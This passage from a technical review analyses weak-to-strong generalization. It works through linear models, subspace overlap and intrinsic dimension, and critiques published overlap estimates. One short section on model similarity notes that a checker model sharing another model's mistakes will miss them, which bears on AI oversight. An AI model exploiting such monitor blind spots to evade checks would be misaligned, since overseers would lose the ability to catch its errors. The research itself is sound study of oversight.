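The student trains on these predictions. It can express $0.6y$ through its principal feature, but $0.49\zeta$ has no correlation with that feature, so on new inputs it predicts $0.6y$, with an error of 0.4² = 0.16.

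| Model | Prediction on new inputs | Truth minus prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$ | $0.4y - 0.49\zeta$ | 0.40 |
| Student | $0.6y$ | $0.4y$ | 0.16 |
| Strong ceiling | $y$ | 0 | 0 |

The student has copied the $0.4y$ part of the teacher's error and dropped the $0.49\zeta$ part. For two inputs with a true label of 1 and noise of 1 and −1, the teacher predicts 1.09 and 0.11, while the student predicts 0.6 for both. The student is more accurate on average, but the teacher is closer on the first input.

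All of the student's remaining error is shrinkage. Its predictions are all 40% too small, so dividing them by 0.6 would make them perfect. Least squares gives the teacher's feature a smaller weight because it is noisy, which is the best choice for the teacher. The student copies this shrinkage even though its own feature has no noise. If the task were only to predict the sign of $y$, the student would always be right, while the teacher would be right about 78% of the time.

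On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the teacher's error is $1-\eta$ and the student's is its square, $(1-\eta)^2$, for any $\eta$. Up to a constant factor, this is the largest improvement that the limit of Medvedev and colleagues permits. The student closes a fraction $\eta$ of the error gap, so the PGR here is 0.6.

Training the strong model directly on the teacher's $n$ true labels would still work much better. The model would quickly learn that its first feature is the label, and its error would be close to zero. Throughout this theory, the strong baseline similarly comes close to the strong ceiling when penalties are small, because the conditions require that $n$ true labels be enough to learn how the strong model's principal features relate to the answer. The theorem can explain why a student outperforms its teacher, but not why anyone with $n$ true labels should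 prefer that student to the strong baseline.

### Benign overfitting

A model overfits when it matches the errors in its training labels. Overfitting is benign if the model still predicts well on new data. The student in the worked example overfits benignly. It matches its pseudo-labels, $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, almost perfectly. The principal feature accounts for $0.6y$. The faint features memorise $0.49\zeta$ separately for each training example, and this memorised part disappears on new inputs.

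The student repeats the teacher's predictions on the inputs it trained on, so its average squared error against the truth is 0.40 there, compared with 0.16 on inputs it has never seen. Comparing student and teacher on the training inputs would suggest that the student had learned all of the teacher's mistakes, so a test for copied errors has to use new inputs.

The student can memorise the noise in its pseudo-labels only if the ridge penalty $\beta$ is much smaller than $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, the mean squared difference between the student's training predictions and its pseudo-labels is at most about one ten-thousandth of the mean squared pseudo-label. With a larger penalty, the student would fit less of the noise in training, but its predictions on new inputs would hardly change as long as the penalty stayed small compared with the principal feature's variance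 of 1.

Xue and colleagues also prove a general version. They assume that the strong ceiling is nearly perfect, and that the student's remainder is uniform enough and its penalty small enough for the student to fit any labels. If $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)y\rVert^2$ is below the teacher's error by a fixed margin, the student matches its pseudo-labels almost exactly and still beats the teacher on new data by at least about that margin. In the worked example, the margin is 0.24.

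The worked example shows that a student can correct its teacher even when it fits the wrong labels, contrary to some earlier theories. In the random-feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues, however, a student that trains for too long loses its gain. Whether fitting an error does harm depends on which features the student uses to fit it.

### When more pseudo-labels do harm

The boundary between principal features and remainder depends on the amount of data. To see this, we can give the strong model in the worked example an extra feature that is proportional to the teacher's noise $\zeta$ and has a variance of 0.0001. With 1,000 pseudo-labels and a total remainder variance of 10, $\gamma$ is 0.01. The scaling factor for the new feature is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01), so the student copies only about 1% of the noise, and its error stays near 0.16.

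With 100,000 pseudo-labels, $\gamma$ falls to 0.0001 and the factor rises to a half. The student then copies half of the $0.49\zeta$, which raises its error to roughly 0.16 + 0.24/4 = 0.22. With even more pseudo-labels, the error approaches the teacher's 0.40. (These figures are rough because 10 million features are too few to meet the theorem's conditions with that many pseudo-labels.) Extra pseudo-labels help the student learn whatever its features can express, including the teacher's mistakes.

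Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, expect the same kind of imitation when the strong features give moderate emphasis to a direction that the teacher has wrongly learned. Their theorem covers a more specific classification problem, in which the teacher is barely more accurate than chance and the strong features can represent the teacher completely. As the number of pseudo-labels grows within a certain range, the student's accuracy rises from chance to almost perfect, even though the student fits every pseudo-label.

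The student succeeds because the strong features emphasise the true direction more than the weak features do. Its raw outputs have the right sign but are close to zero, so its squared error would be no better than that of a model that always predicts zero. Xue and colleagues cover a wider range of feature distributions and identify one quantity that determines which errors persist in the student, but their measure would not detect this success. Wu and Sahai also find settings in which a strong model trained directly on the $n$ true labels does no better than guessing, while the student trained on many poor pseudo-labels succeeds.

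## Should the two models' representations be similar or different?

The two theorems seem to imply opposite criteria for choosing a teacher. Dong and colleagues favour a teacher whose features differ from the student's, because the student then inherits less noise. Xue and colleagues favour one whose features cover as much of the student's as possible, because the student then copies fewer mistakes.

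### Two discrepancies that move together

The theorems concern different discrepancies. For Dong and colleagues, it is better if the part of the teacher's subspace outside the student's, which has $d_w - d_{sw}$ dimensions, is large. For Xue and colleagues, it is better if the part of the student's subspace outside the teacher's, which has $d_s - d_{sw}$ dimensions, is small. With $d_s = 100$, $d_w = 200$ and an overlap of 10, the first part has 190 dimensions and the second has 90.

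This distinction alone does not settle whether the representations should be similar or different, because both numbers depend on the same overlap. If the models' intrinsic dimensions are fixed, each additional shared dimension reduces both numbers. For example, raising the overlap from 10 to 90 reduces the teacher's surplus to 110 and the student's to 10. A teacher with more dimensions could cover more of the student's subspace and still have many left over, but it would need more true labels to limit its own noise.

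The conflict disappears once we ask which dimensions the models share. Label noise affects all of the teacher's directions equally, so we can work out how much noise the student inherits by counting dimensions. How much signal the student misses depends on which directions the true answer has components along. If it has none along some direction in the student's subspace, the student misses no signal when the teacher lacks that direction.

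### One formula for both kinds of error

Neither paper gives an exact formula that combines the two effects, but one can be derived in a few steps. The derivation assumes Gaussian features, no ridge penalty and unlimited pseudo-labels. Each input is represented by a vector $z$ of independent standard normal variables, and the true answer is $v \cdot z$ for some fixed target vector $v$. Each linear model also corresponds to a vector, and the average squared difference between two models' predictions equals the squared distance between their vectors. $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_w$ denote the projections onto $V_s$ and $V_w$.

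1. The best vector available to the teacher is $\Pi_w v$. It misses $(I - \Pi_w)v$, whose squared length is the approximation error $\rho_w$. Because the features are Gaussian, the missed part is independent of everything the teacher's features contain, so it acts like extra label noise. Trained on $n$ labels, the teacher arrives at $\Pi_w v + e$, where $e$ is a random error in $V_w$. In each of the $d_w$ directions, the expected square of $e$ is $(\sigma^2 + \rho_w)/(n - d_w - 1)$.
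2. The student learns the projection of the teacher's vector onto its own subspace, $\Pi_s(\Pi_w v + e)$.
3. Subtracting this from the truth leaves $(I - \Pi_s)v + \Pi_s(I - \Pi_w)v - \Pi_s e$. The first piece is perpendicular to the other two, and $e$ averages zero, so the expected squares add up.

The student's expected error is therefore

$$\rho_s + \big\lVert \Pi_s(I-\Pi_w)v \big\rVert^2 + (\sigma^2+\rho_w)\,\frac{d_{sw}}{n-d_w-1}$$

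and the teacher's is

$$\rho_w + (\sigma^2+\rho_w)\,\frac{d_w}{n-d_w-1}$$

The student's error comes from signal that its features cannot represent, signal that its features can represent but the teacher's cannot, and the teacher's noise in the shared directions. The second of these is the term in Xue and colleagues' theorem, without penalties. In their worked example with $\eta = 0.6$ and plenty of true labels, the formulas give errors of 0.16 for the student and 0.40 for the teacher, as before.

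*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) gives a closely related analysis for high-dimensional linear regression. It divides the student's error into error passed on by the teacher, error from fitting the teacher's labels, and a term that projects the teacher's "blind spots" onto the subspace that the student has learned. More pseudo-labels can remove the fitting error but not the blind spots.

The blind-spot term covers directions that the student represents well and the teacher does not. Under least squares, the student fails to correct the teacher's errors in these directions. Its features could express the missing signal, but the pseudo-labels contain none of it, so the student learns a weight of zero. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) instead describes these directions as allowing the student to correct some of the teacher's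 errors.

### When each piece of advice applies

With very many true labels, the noise term vanishes and the only remaining error comes from missed signal. Extra overlap then cannot hurt, and covering the missed signal helps. Xue and colleagues study this case.

Dong and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the approximation errors are negligible. The missed signal cannot exceed $\rho_w$, so inherited noise is the main problem when $\rho_w is small enough. They assume that $\rho_w$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, which is not quite enough. With 401 true labels and an overlap of 10, the student inherits only $\sigma^2/20$ of noise, so missed signal matters once it approaches that level. Dong and colleagues give an upper bound on the student's bias and note that a more precise statement would require assumptions about the task; the formula shows that the missing information is the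 direction of $v$.

When the teacher shares a direction in the student's subspace, the student recovers the variance of the true answers along that direction but also picks up about $(\sigma^2+\rho_w)/(n-d_w-1)$ of the teacher's noise. Overlap therefore helps along directions where the variance exceeds this noise, and does more harm than good along the rest.

### A case where overlap first helps and then hurts

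This example again uses $d_s = 100$, $d_w = 200$ and $n = 401$, with label noise of variance 0.1. The true answers have variance 1, spread equally over ten perpendicular directions in the student's subspace, so the student can represent them exactly. The teacher shares some of the student's directions, starting with those ten, and its other directions carry no signal.

| Shared directions | Teacher's error | Student's error | PGR |
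|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.515 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Each of the first ten shared directions gives the student another tenth of the signal. Each one after that adds 0.0005 of noise but no signal. The strong baseline has an error of 0.033, so the student outperforms it with 10 to 66 shared directions.

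The student's error rises more when the teacher lacks a relevant direction than when the two models share an irrelevant one. If the teacher lacks one of the ten relevant directions, the error rises from 0.005 to 0.109, more than three times the strong baseline's error. Sharing one irrelevant direction adds about 1/200 as much error. If the teacher were trained on 211 true labels instead of 401, sharing an irrelevant direction would add 0.01, so the trade-off depends on how well trained the teacher is.

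The number of shared directions also doesn't predict the outcome on its own. The best student in the table has an overlap of 10 with its teacher. But if the ten shared directions include none of the relevant ones, the teacher's error is 2.1 and the student's is 1.055, slightly worse than always predicting zero.

The PGR doesn't reflect this difference either. It is about 0.5 both at zero overlap, where the student has learned nothing, and at full overlap, where the student's error is 0.05.

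In theory, sharing one direction could work better than sharing these ten, because a single weak feature could combine all ten in the right proportions. A teacher with that feature and no other shared direction would have an overlap of 1, and the student's error would fall to 0.0005. But models are pretrained for many tasks. For the same pair to work on all of them, the two models must share the directions relevant to each task, and on any one task most of those directions only pass on noise.

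### The link to misfit

An older line of theory measures the student's disagreement with its teacher after training. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the average squared difference between their predictions the misfit. They prove that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit if the strong model can represent the truth and its possible functions form a convex set, as those of a linear output layer do. The proof is again the Pythagorean theorem for a projection. On the student's own $N$ training inputs, the expected noise part of the misfit is

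$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d_w-d_{sw}}{n-d_w-1}\left(1-\frac{d_s}{N}\right)$$

which is exactly the teacher's variance minus the student's in the theorem of Dong and colleagues. So the variance reduction is noise on which the student disagrees with its teacher. In the table, the misfit with ten shared directions is 0.095, which takes the error from 0.1 to 0.005. With none, the misfit is 1.1, although the student is useless, so a large misfit can simply indicate a bad teacher. If the strong features cannot represent the truth, the student may also disagree with correct parts of the teacher's predictions, and the gain can then be smaller than the misfit.

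### Do models with similar errors gain less?

So far, the case for dissimilar models rests on theory and small constructed tasks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested language models but compared their outputs rather than their features. Two models with different features can give the same answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about feature subspaces.

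Their measure is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each gets 80% right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, CAPA is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 12% of questions, three times as many as expected by chance. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. On multiple-choice questions, it also distinguishes between models that give the same wrong answer and models that give different wrong answers.

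The adjustment for accuracy matters here because when two good models agree, they are usually both correct. In the combined formula, sharing the correct answer helps and sharing noise hurts. CAPA removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, so a high value mostly reflects shared mistakes. This makes it a better measure of harmful overlap than a raw similarity score, though it cannot separate mistakes caused by noise from those caused by missing features.

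Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all twelve pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training each strong student, they used CAPA to measure its similarity to the fine-tuned weak teacher. The more similar the two were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85.

Much of that correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts out poor at a task will disagree with a fine-tuned teacher and will also have more to learn. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but means that similarity explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. They note that correlation doesn't establish cause, and that an experiment would need a way to make models less similar without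 making them less capable.

On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the teachers and 86.3% for strong models trained on true labels (the "ceiling" models). To find out where the gain came from, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model answered them correctly. When only the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The student's pretrained knowledge evidently outweighed the teacher's mistakes on most of these questions.

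On questions that the teacher got right and a strong model trained on true labels got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to knowledge passed on by the teacher. That conclusion is too strong, because two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. A second strong model trained on true labels would also get some of these questions right, so only the student's accuracy above that model's would be evidence of knowledge from the teacher. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student combining everything the teacher and the first strong model know would reach 89.2% accuracy, above the usual ceiling.

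They then studied 130 language models from a public leaderboard, all from early 2025 or before. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. More capable models made more similar errors, even after the adjustment for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

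If the errors of teachers and students also become more alike, weak-to-strong gains could shrink as models improve. The leaderboard data don't show this directly, because they compare models of similar accuracy, while the models in a weak-to-strong pair differ in accuracy. Similar errors are a more direct concern when people use one model to oversee another, because a checker that makes the same mistakes will miss them.

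### When the unshared features are spurious

The two models' features can also differ because one model relies on coincidental patterns in the data. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may partly identify the animal from the background. That works for most photographs but fails for those with unusual backgrounds. Liu and colleagues study a teacher that mixes background information with the features that determine the answer, and a student that separates the two more cleanly. Both models can represent the true answer exactly, so all error comes from noisy labels.

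If the minority makes up the same share of the teacher's labelled examples and the student's pseudo-labelled ones, the result agrees with the variance theorem. With enough pseudo-labels, the student outperforms the teacher, and the gain grows as their background features become less similar. The student also handles test data with a larger minority share better than the teacher does, because it discards much of the teacher's noise in the background features.

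When the shares differ, low similarity no longer guarantees a gain. Let $m_n$ be the minority's share of the teacher's $n$ labelled examples, $m_N$ its share of the pseudo-labelled ones and $m_t$ its share of the test data. Let $\Delta^2$ be the squared distance between the groups' average backgrounds, divided by the variance within a group. For a teacher with one background feature and a student whose background features are unrelated to it, the theorem gives errors proportional to

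$$\text{teacher: } 2 + (m_t-m_n)^2\Delta^2 \qquad\quad \text{student: } 1 + (m_N-m_n)^2\Delta^2$$

When $m_n = 0.4$, $m_t = 0.5$ and $\Delta^2 = 20$, the teacher's error is 2.2 units. If the student's examples also contain 40% minority cases, its error is 1.0. If they contain 10%, its error is 2.8 and it no longer improves on the teacher, even though neither model's features have changed.

The explanation is similar to why a fitted straight line is most reliable near the average of its data. In effect, the teacher fits a line that describes how its predictions should change with the background, and noise makes the slope wrong. A student without the matching background feature cannot copy the slope, so it learns the height of the line at the average background of its own examples. The slope error has no effect if that average is the same as the teacher's, but otherwise it becomes an error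 in the shared features that determine the answer.

The combined formula does not account for this effect because it assumes that both training sets come from the same distribution. Overlap depends on both the data and the two models, and noise that is harmless in one set of examples can be harmful in another.

However, the size of the effect in the theorem is doubtful. Liu and colleagues define the majority and minority as two separate clusters, but the covariance matrix in their proof omits the spread between them. Their formula therefore fits a case where all backgrounds shift together. With two real clusters, the teacher's examples cover a wider range of backgrounds and determine the slope much better. If the labelled set is large, the errors in the example become about 2.1 for the teacher and 1.3 for the student. The shift still makes the student worse, since 1.3 is more than 1.0, but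 the student now beats its teacher.

### Shifts in real data

Liu and colleagues' experiments on real images are better evidence that such shifts matter. The researchers used five pretrained vision models and four datasets with misleading regularities, such as waterbirds usually appearing in front of water. They kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only the output layer, as in the theory.

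When the teacher had learned from balanced groups, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from the original data, in which the minority made up at most 5%, the average gain was positive on all four datasets when the student's data were equally unbalanced, but balancing the student's data made the gain smaller. Collecting more varied examples for the student could therefore reduce its advantage over the teacher. These experiments varied the groups' shares, not the similarity of the models, so they support the prediction about shifts but do not test whether dissimilar features help.

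Retraining the student on its most confident examples, as Liu and colleagues propose, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and group shares. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the datasets. When the teacher's data are unbalanced and the student's are balanced, part of the benefit comes from the confident subset containing fewer minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the teacher's.

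Larger distribution shifts can make the student less accurate than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones for the student. The student was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption. Jeon and colleagues did not compare the models' features, so it is unclear whether the student copied the teacher's errors along feature directions the two models share or lost correct information that only the teacher's features contained.

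In the RAVEN experiments, teachers that differed only in their random starting point varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The RAVEN method takes advantage of this by training the student on a weighted mixture of several teachers' labels. The student first learns from examples on which all the teachers agree. It then adjusts the teachers' weights along with its own output layer, and it usually gives the largest weight to the most accurate teacher without seeing any true labels. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN improved results over the best alternative method for each task by 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on learning people's preferences.

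## Can overlap and intrinsic dimension be measured in real models?

Dong and colleagues chose the two intrinsic dimensions and the overlap themselves in their synthetic task, but they had to estimate all three from data for real pretrained models. Anyone can measure the dimensions after choosing one of several definitions. The overlap is a bigger problem because the published values follow almost entirely from the sizes of the models, and would be about the same if the two models' features were unrelated.

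### Four meanings of "intrinsic dimension"

The variance theorem uses the rank of the covariance matrix, which requires a cutoff for real features. Dong and colleagues use a truncated rank, the number of highest-variance directions needed to cover more than 99% of the total variance.

Xue and colleagues define intrinsic dimension as the total variance divided by the variance in the largest direction, which requires no cutoff. Dong and colleagues use the same definition, up to constant factors, in the ridge-regression version of their theory.

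These definitions can give very different answers. Suppose a model's features have 1,000 independent directions, with variances 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Measure | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 1,000 |
| Directions covering 99.9% of the variance | 378 |
| Directions covering 99% | 57 |
| Directions covering 90% | 6 |
| Total variance divided by the largest | 1.6 |

Even when two models are measured with the same cutoff, the choice of cutoff can change which one has the lower dimension. If a model has 95% of its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over 1,000 others, its dimension is 1 at the 90% cutoff but about 800 at 99%. A model with its variance spread evenly over 50 directions has a dimension close to 50 at both cutoffs.

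A third definition comes from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. It counts trainable parameters instead of feature directions. Starting from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, fine-tuning may change them only through $d$ adjustable numbers $\theta_d$, which a fixed random matrix $R$ spreads over all the weights:

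$$\theta = \theta_0 + R\,\theta_d$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which the model still reaches a chosen share of its full fine-tuned performance, usually 90%.

A manifold is a possibly curved surface, and its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has manifold dimension 1, because one angle identifies each point, but the covariance matrix of its points has rank 2. A curve that winds through 100 perpendicular directions still has manifold dimension 1, but its rank is 100. The rank is the relevant number for the variance theorem, because a linear output layer on features that lie along this curve has 100 independent weights with which to fit noise.

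### A problem with manifold estimates

Most studies of how dimension changes inside neural networks try to estimate manifold dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the usual estimators do not track it. Their proof relies on the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they cannot stretch the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Such a layer can't turn a curve into a surface, so the true manifold dimension can fall from one layer to the next but never rise.

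The estimates do rise, typically in the early layers, in both image and language models, so they are unreliable even for comparing layers. A language model's finite vocabulary allows only finitely many inputs of a given length, so its possible feature vectors are separate points, which form a manifold of dimension zero. Yet Schulte and Rügamer found estimates well above zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and these estimates increased in the early layers.

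All the estimators they examined (MLE, TwoNN and Gride) compare distances to near neighbours. For a single point whose nearest neighbour is at distance $r_1$ and second nearest at $r_2$, the basic estimate is $1/\ln(r_2/r_1)$. With distances of 1 and 2, this is 1.4. If both distances grow by 10, to 11 and 12, the estimate rises to 11.5. Similarly, in the early layers of the language models, distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards 1 and the estimates went up.

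This criticism does not apply to the other three definitions. Covariance rank can increase from layer to layer. For example, a layer that turns one number $x$ into the pair $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ bends a line into a corner, which raises the rank from 1 to 2 but leaves the manifold dimension at 1. The parameter count describes how a model adapts to a task and does not involve distances between feature vectors.

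The same experiments give some support to covariance-based measures. Schulte and Rügamer found that the manifold estimates rise and fall much like the entropy of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. They recommend reporting this entropy alongside the usual estimates. In the 1,000-direction example, the entropy is the same as if the variance were spread evenly over about five directions.

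### Do stronger models have fewer dimensions?

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger language models need fewer trainable parameters. Dong and colleagues cite this as evidence that students commonly have lower intrinsic dimensions than teachers, but two of their three experiments with real data use truncated rank instead of parameter counts.

On sentiment classification, where they did count parameters, the student needed 700 and the four teachers needed between 4,000 and 8,500. The gap is large, but the student, Electra, was also pretrained differently from the teachers, which were all BERT models. The count did not fall steadily with size among the BERT models, which needed 7,000, 8,500, 8,000 and 4,000 parameters, from smallest to largest.

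The truncated ranks are less consistent. On images of coloured digits, the student had 28 dimensions and its teachers had 117 to 128. On photographs of faces, the student had 443. Three teachers had more, between 522 and 615, but the two smallest, ResNet18 and ResNet34, had far fewer, at 194 and 150.

Part of the reason is that a model's rank cannot exceed its number of features, often called its width. ResNet18 and ResNet34 produce 512 features per image, the larger ResNets 2,048, and the student in the face experiment 768. Anyone who claims that stronger models have lower intrinsic dimension needs to specify the definition and, if it is a rank, consider width.

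### Three experiments with real data

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on three datasets. In each, they fixed one student and varied the teacher.

The experiment closest to the theory used UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs labelled with ages from 0 to 116. The student was CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model pretrained to match pictures with captions. The five teachers were ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, with 18 to 152 layers. The researchers froze all the pretrained features and trained only linear output layers, with a tiny ridge penalty, on up to 20,000 photographs. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured squared error in predicted age.

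ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits in different colours, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The student was DINOv2-S14, an image model pretrained without labels, and the teachers were four ResNets. Here too the features stayed frozen, but the output layers were trained with a classification loss instead of squared error. Dong and colleagues picked teachers with similar intrinsic dimensions so that differences in $d_w$ would not obscure the effect of overlap.

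The third dataset, SST-2, consists of phrases from film reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative. The teachers were BERT models with 4 to 41 million parameters, and the student was Electra, which has about 110 million. Training could change all of the models' weights. The students also used the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which can make a student disagree with its teacher for reasons outside the variance theorem, so SST-2 is the weakest test of the theory.

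On UTKFace, students generally beat their teachers when both $n$ and $N$ were large enough. PGR and OPR fell as the number of true labels increased. They rose with the number of pseudo-labels, but the gains shrank as more were added. With many true labels, the strong baseline could overtake the student. These trends agree with the theory.

Dong and colleagues also report larger gains when $d_{sw}/d_w$ was lower, that is, when the student's features covered a smaller share of the teacher's. They found this on all three datasets and take it as evidence that discrepancies between student and teacher help, but that conclusion depends on how they estimated $d_{sw}$.

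### Aligning two models with a random matrix

On UTKFace, CLIP's feature subspace sits in a space of 768 dimensions and ResNet50's in a space of 2,048. There is no angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other until someone specifies how the two spaces line up. Dong and colleagues do this with a random matrix $\Gamma$ and estimate the overlap as

$$d_{sw} \approx \lVert \mathbf{V}_s^\top\,\Gamma\,\mathbf{V}_w \rVert_F^2$$

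They argue that this preserves the essential information because the intrinsic dimensions are much smaller than the numbers of features. A suitable random matrix can preserve lengths and angles within one model's feature space. But overlap is a relation between two models, and a random matrix gives the teacher's subspace an arbitrary orientation relative to the student's.

We can calculate the result in advance. If $\Gamma$ is a random rotation of a $D$-dimensional space, the expected estimate is just the chance overlap of two random subspaces:

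$$\frac{d_s\,d_w}{D}$$

This does not depend on what either model's features represent. For models of different widths, $D$ can be the width of the wider or the narrower model, depending on the scale of $\Gamma$. With the best-fitting choice for each dataset, the formula reproduces all nine published estimates for the two image datasets closely:

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher's width | $d_w$ | Chance formula | Result | Published $d_{sw}$ |
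|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 443 × 194/512 | 167.9 | 167.64 |
| UTKFace, ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 443 × 150/512 | 129.8 | 129.97 |
| UTKFace, ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 443 × 522/768 | 301.1 | 301.06 |
| UTKFace, ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 443 × 615/768 | 354.7 | 354.52 |
| UTKFace, ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 443 × 589/768 | 339.7 | 339.90 |
| ColoredMNIST, ResNet-18-D | 512 | 117 | 28 × 117/512 | 6.40 | 6.23 |
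| ColoredMNIST, ResNet-34-D | 512 | 127 | 28 × 127/512 | 6.95 | 7.07 |
| ColoredMNIST, ResNet101 | 2,048 | 121 | 28 × 121/2,048 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| ColoredMNIST, ResNet152 | 2,048 | 128 | 28 × 128/2,048 | 1.75 | 1.88 |

The five UTKFace values are within 0.2% of the formula. The last two ColoredMNIST values are 5% and 7% above it, which is two to three times the scatter expected from a random matrix. Even if that excess is real, it is only about a tenth of one dimension out of a possible 28.

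The estimate cannot work because it relies on each model's covariance matrix, which is an average over all the photographs and so does not depend on their order. If we shuffled the photographs for the teacher only, its features for one face would be paired with the student's features for another. Any real relation between the models would disappear, but the estimate would stay the same.

The random-matrix estimate would also miss a perfect match. If the teacher were a copy of CLIP with its feature coordinates rotated, the two models would carry exactly the same information and their overlap would be 443, but the estimate would be about 443²/768, or 256.

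Dong and colleagues conclude from their UTKFace estimates that the weak and strong subspaces are not aligned in practice. The estimates cannot support this conclusion, because they would look the same for aligned and unaligned models.

### The scale of the random matrix

The chance formula fits UTKFace only if we divide by the width of the narrower model, and ColoredMNIST only if we divide by the width of the wider one. Dong and colleagues describe $\Gamma$ as a random unitary matrix, which would normally mean that it preserves lengths when it maps the narrower space into the wider one, making the wider model's width the right divisor. Dividing by the narrower width corresponds to a common scaling for random projections from the wider space to the narrower one, which preserves lengths only on average. The publication record lists neither code nor a correction, so we have to infer the scaling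 from the numbers.

With the scaling that fits UTKFace, the estimate can exceed the maximum possible overlap. For example, a student with 600 dimensions and 768 features, paired with a 512-feature teacher, would get an expected overlap of $600/512$ times $d_w$, although the true overlap cannot exceed $d_w$.

The conclusion on ColoredMNIST also depends on the choice of scale. The published overlaps are about 6 to 7 for the two narrower teachers and below 2 for the two wider ones, and Dong and colleagues link this difference to the gains. With the UTKFace scaling, the divisor would be 384, the student's width, for all four teachers. The overlaps would then be 8.5, 9.3, 8.8 and 9.3, and the difference would disappear.

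### The procedure for sentiment classification

For SST-2, the features are those of the kernel regime, with one rate of change per weight, so each phrase has millions of features. Dong and colleagues sampled weights to reduce both models to the same number of features, 1% of the smaller model's parameter count. They then approximated the leading directions and calculated the overlap directly.

Two models can have the same number of features without sharing a coordinate system. The thousandth sampled weight in Electra has no particular connection to the thousandth in a BERT model. If the two sets of directions were randomly oriented, the chance formula would give overlaps of 111, 53, 19 and 7 for the four teachers, from smallest to largest. The published values are 81, 39, 26 and 8.5. The match is rougher than for the image models, with errors of up to about 35%, but it should not be exact,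 because sampling weights is not the same as applying a random rotation. The predicted and published overlaps rank the teachers in the same order, and most of the decline comes from the divisor, which grows from 44,000 to 414,000 as the teachers get larger.

The procedure also mixes two definitions of dimension. It takes $d_s$ and $d_w$ from the parameter-count method and uses them to decide how many directions of the feature covariance to keep. A model that can adapt to a task through 700 random combinations of its weights does not necessarily have most of its feature variance in 700 directions.

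### What the experiments still support

The results with added noise do not involve the overlap estimate. Dong and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the training ages in UTKFace and randomly flipped labels in ColoredMNIST and SST-2, with probabilities of up to 30% in SST-2. More noise led to higher PGR and OPR on all three datasets. This is good evidence that removing variance accounts for part of the gain in real models. It doesn't show that the student removes noise because its features differ from the teacher's, since regularisation or early stopping could have a similar effect.

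The trends with sample size also stand, including the shrinking advantage over the strong baseline as true labels became more plentiful.

The evidence about overlap fails the check. On UTKFace, the published ratio $d_{sw}/d_w$ takes only two values, about 0.87 for the two 512-feature teachers and 0.58 for the three 2,048-feature ones. The finding that students gained more at lower ratios therefore only restates that they gained more from the wider ResNets. All the teachers in one group also have a lower intrinsic dimension than the student, and all those in the other have a higher one. The five teachers thus provide only one comparison, between two groups that differ in width, depth and intrinsic dimension at the same time.

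Those differences could affect the scores even if overlap had no effect. With 1,000 true labels, the variance formula gives ResNet101 about nine times as much variance as ResNet34, because ResNet101 fits 615 dimensions instead of 150. A noisier teacher leaves more noise for the student to remove, which tends to raise PGR. The larger ResNets' features may also suit the task better, which would change the teacher's bias. A comparison of the ResNets' scores needs to account for both variance and bias.

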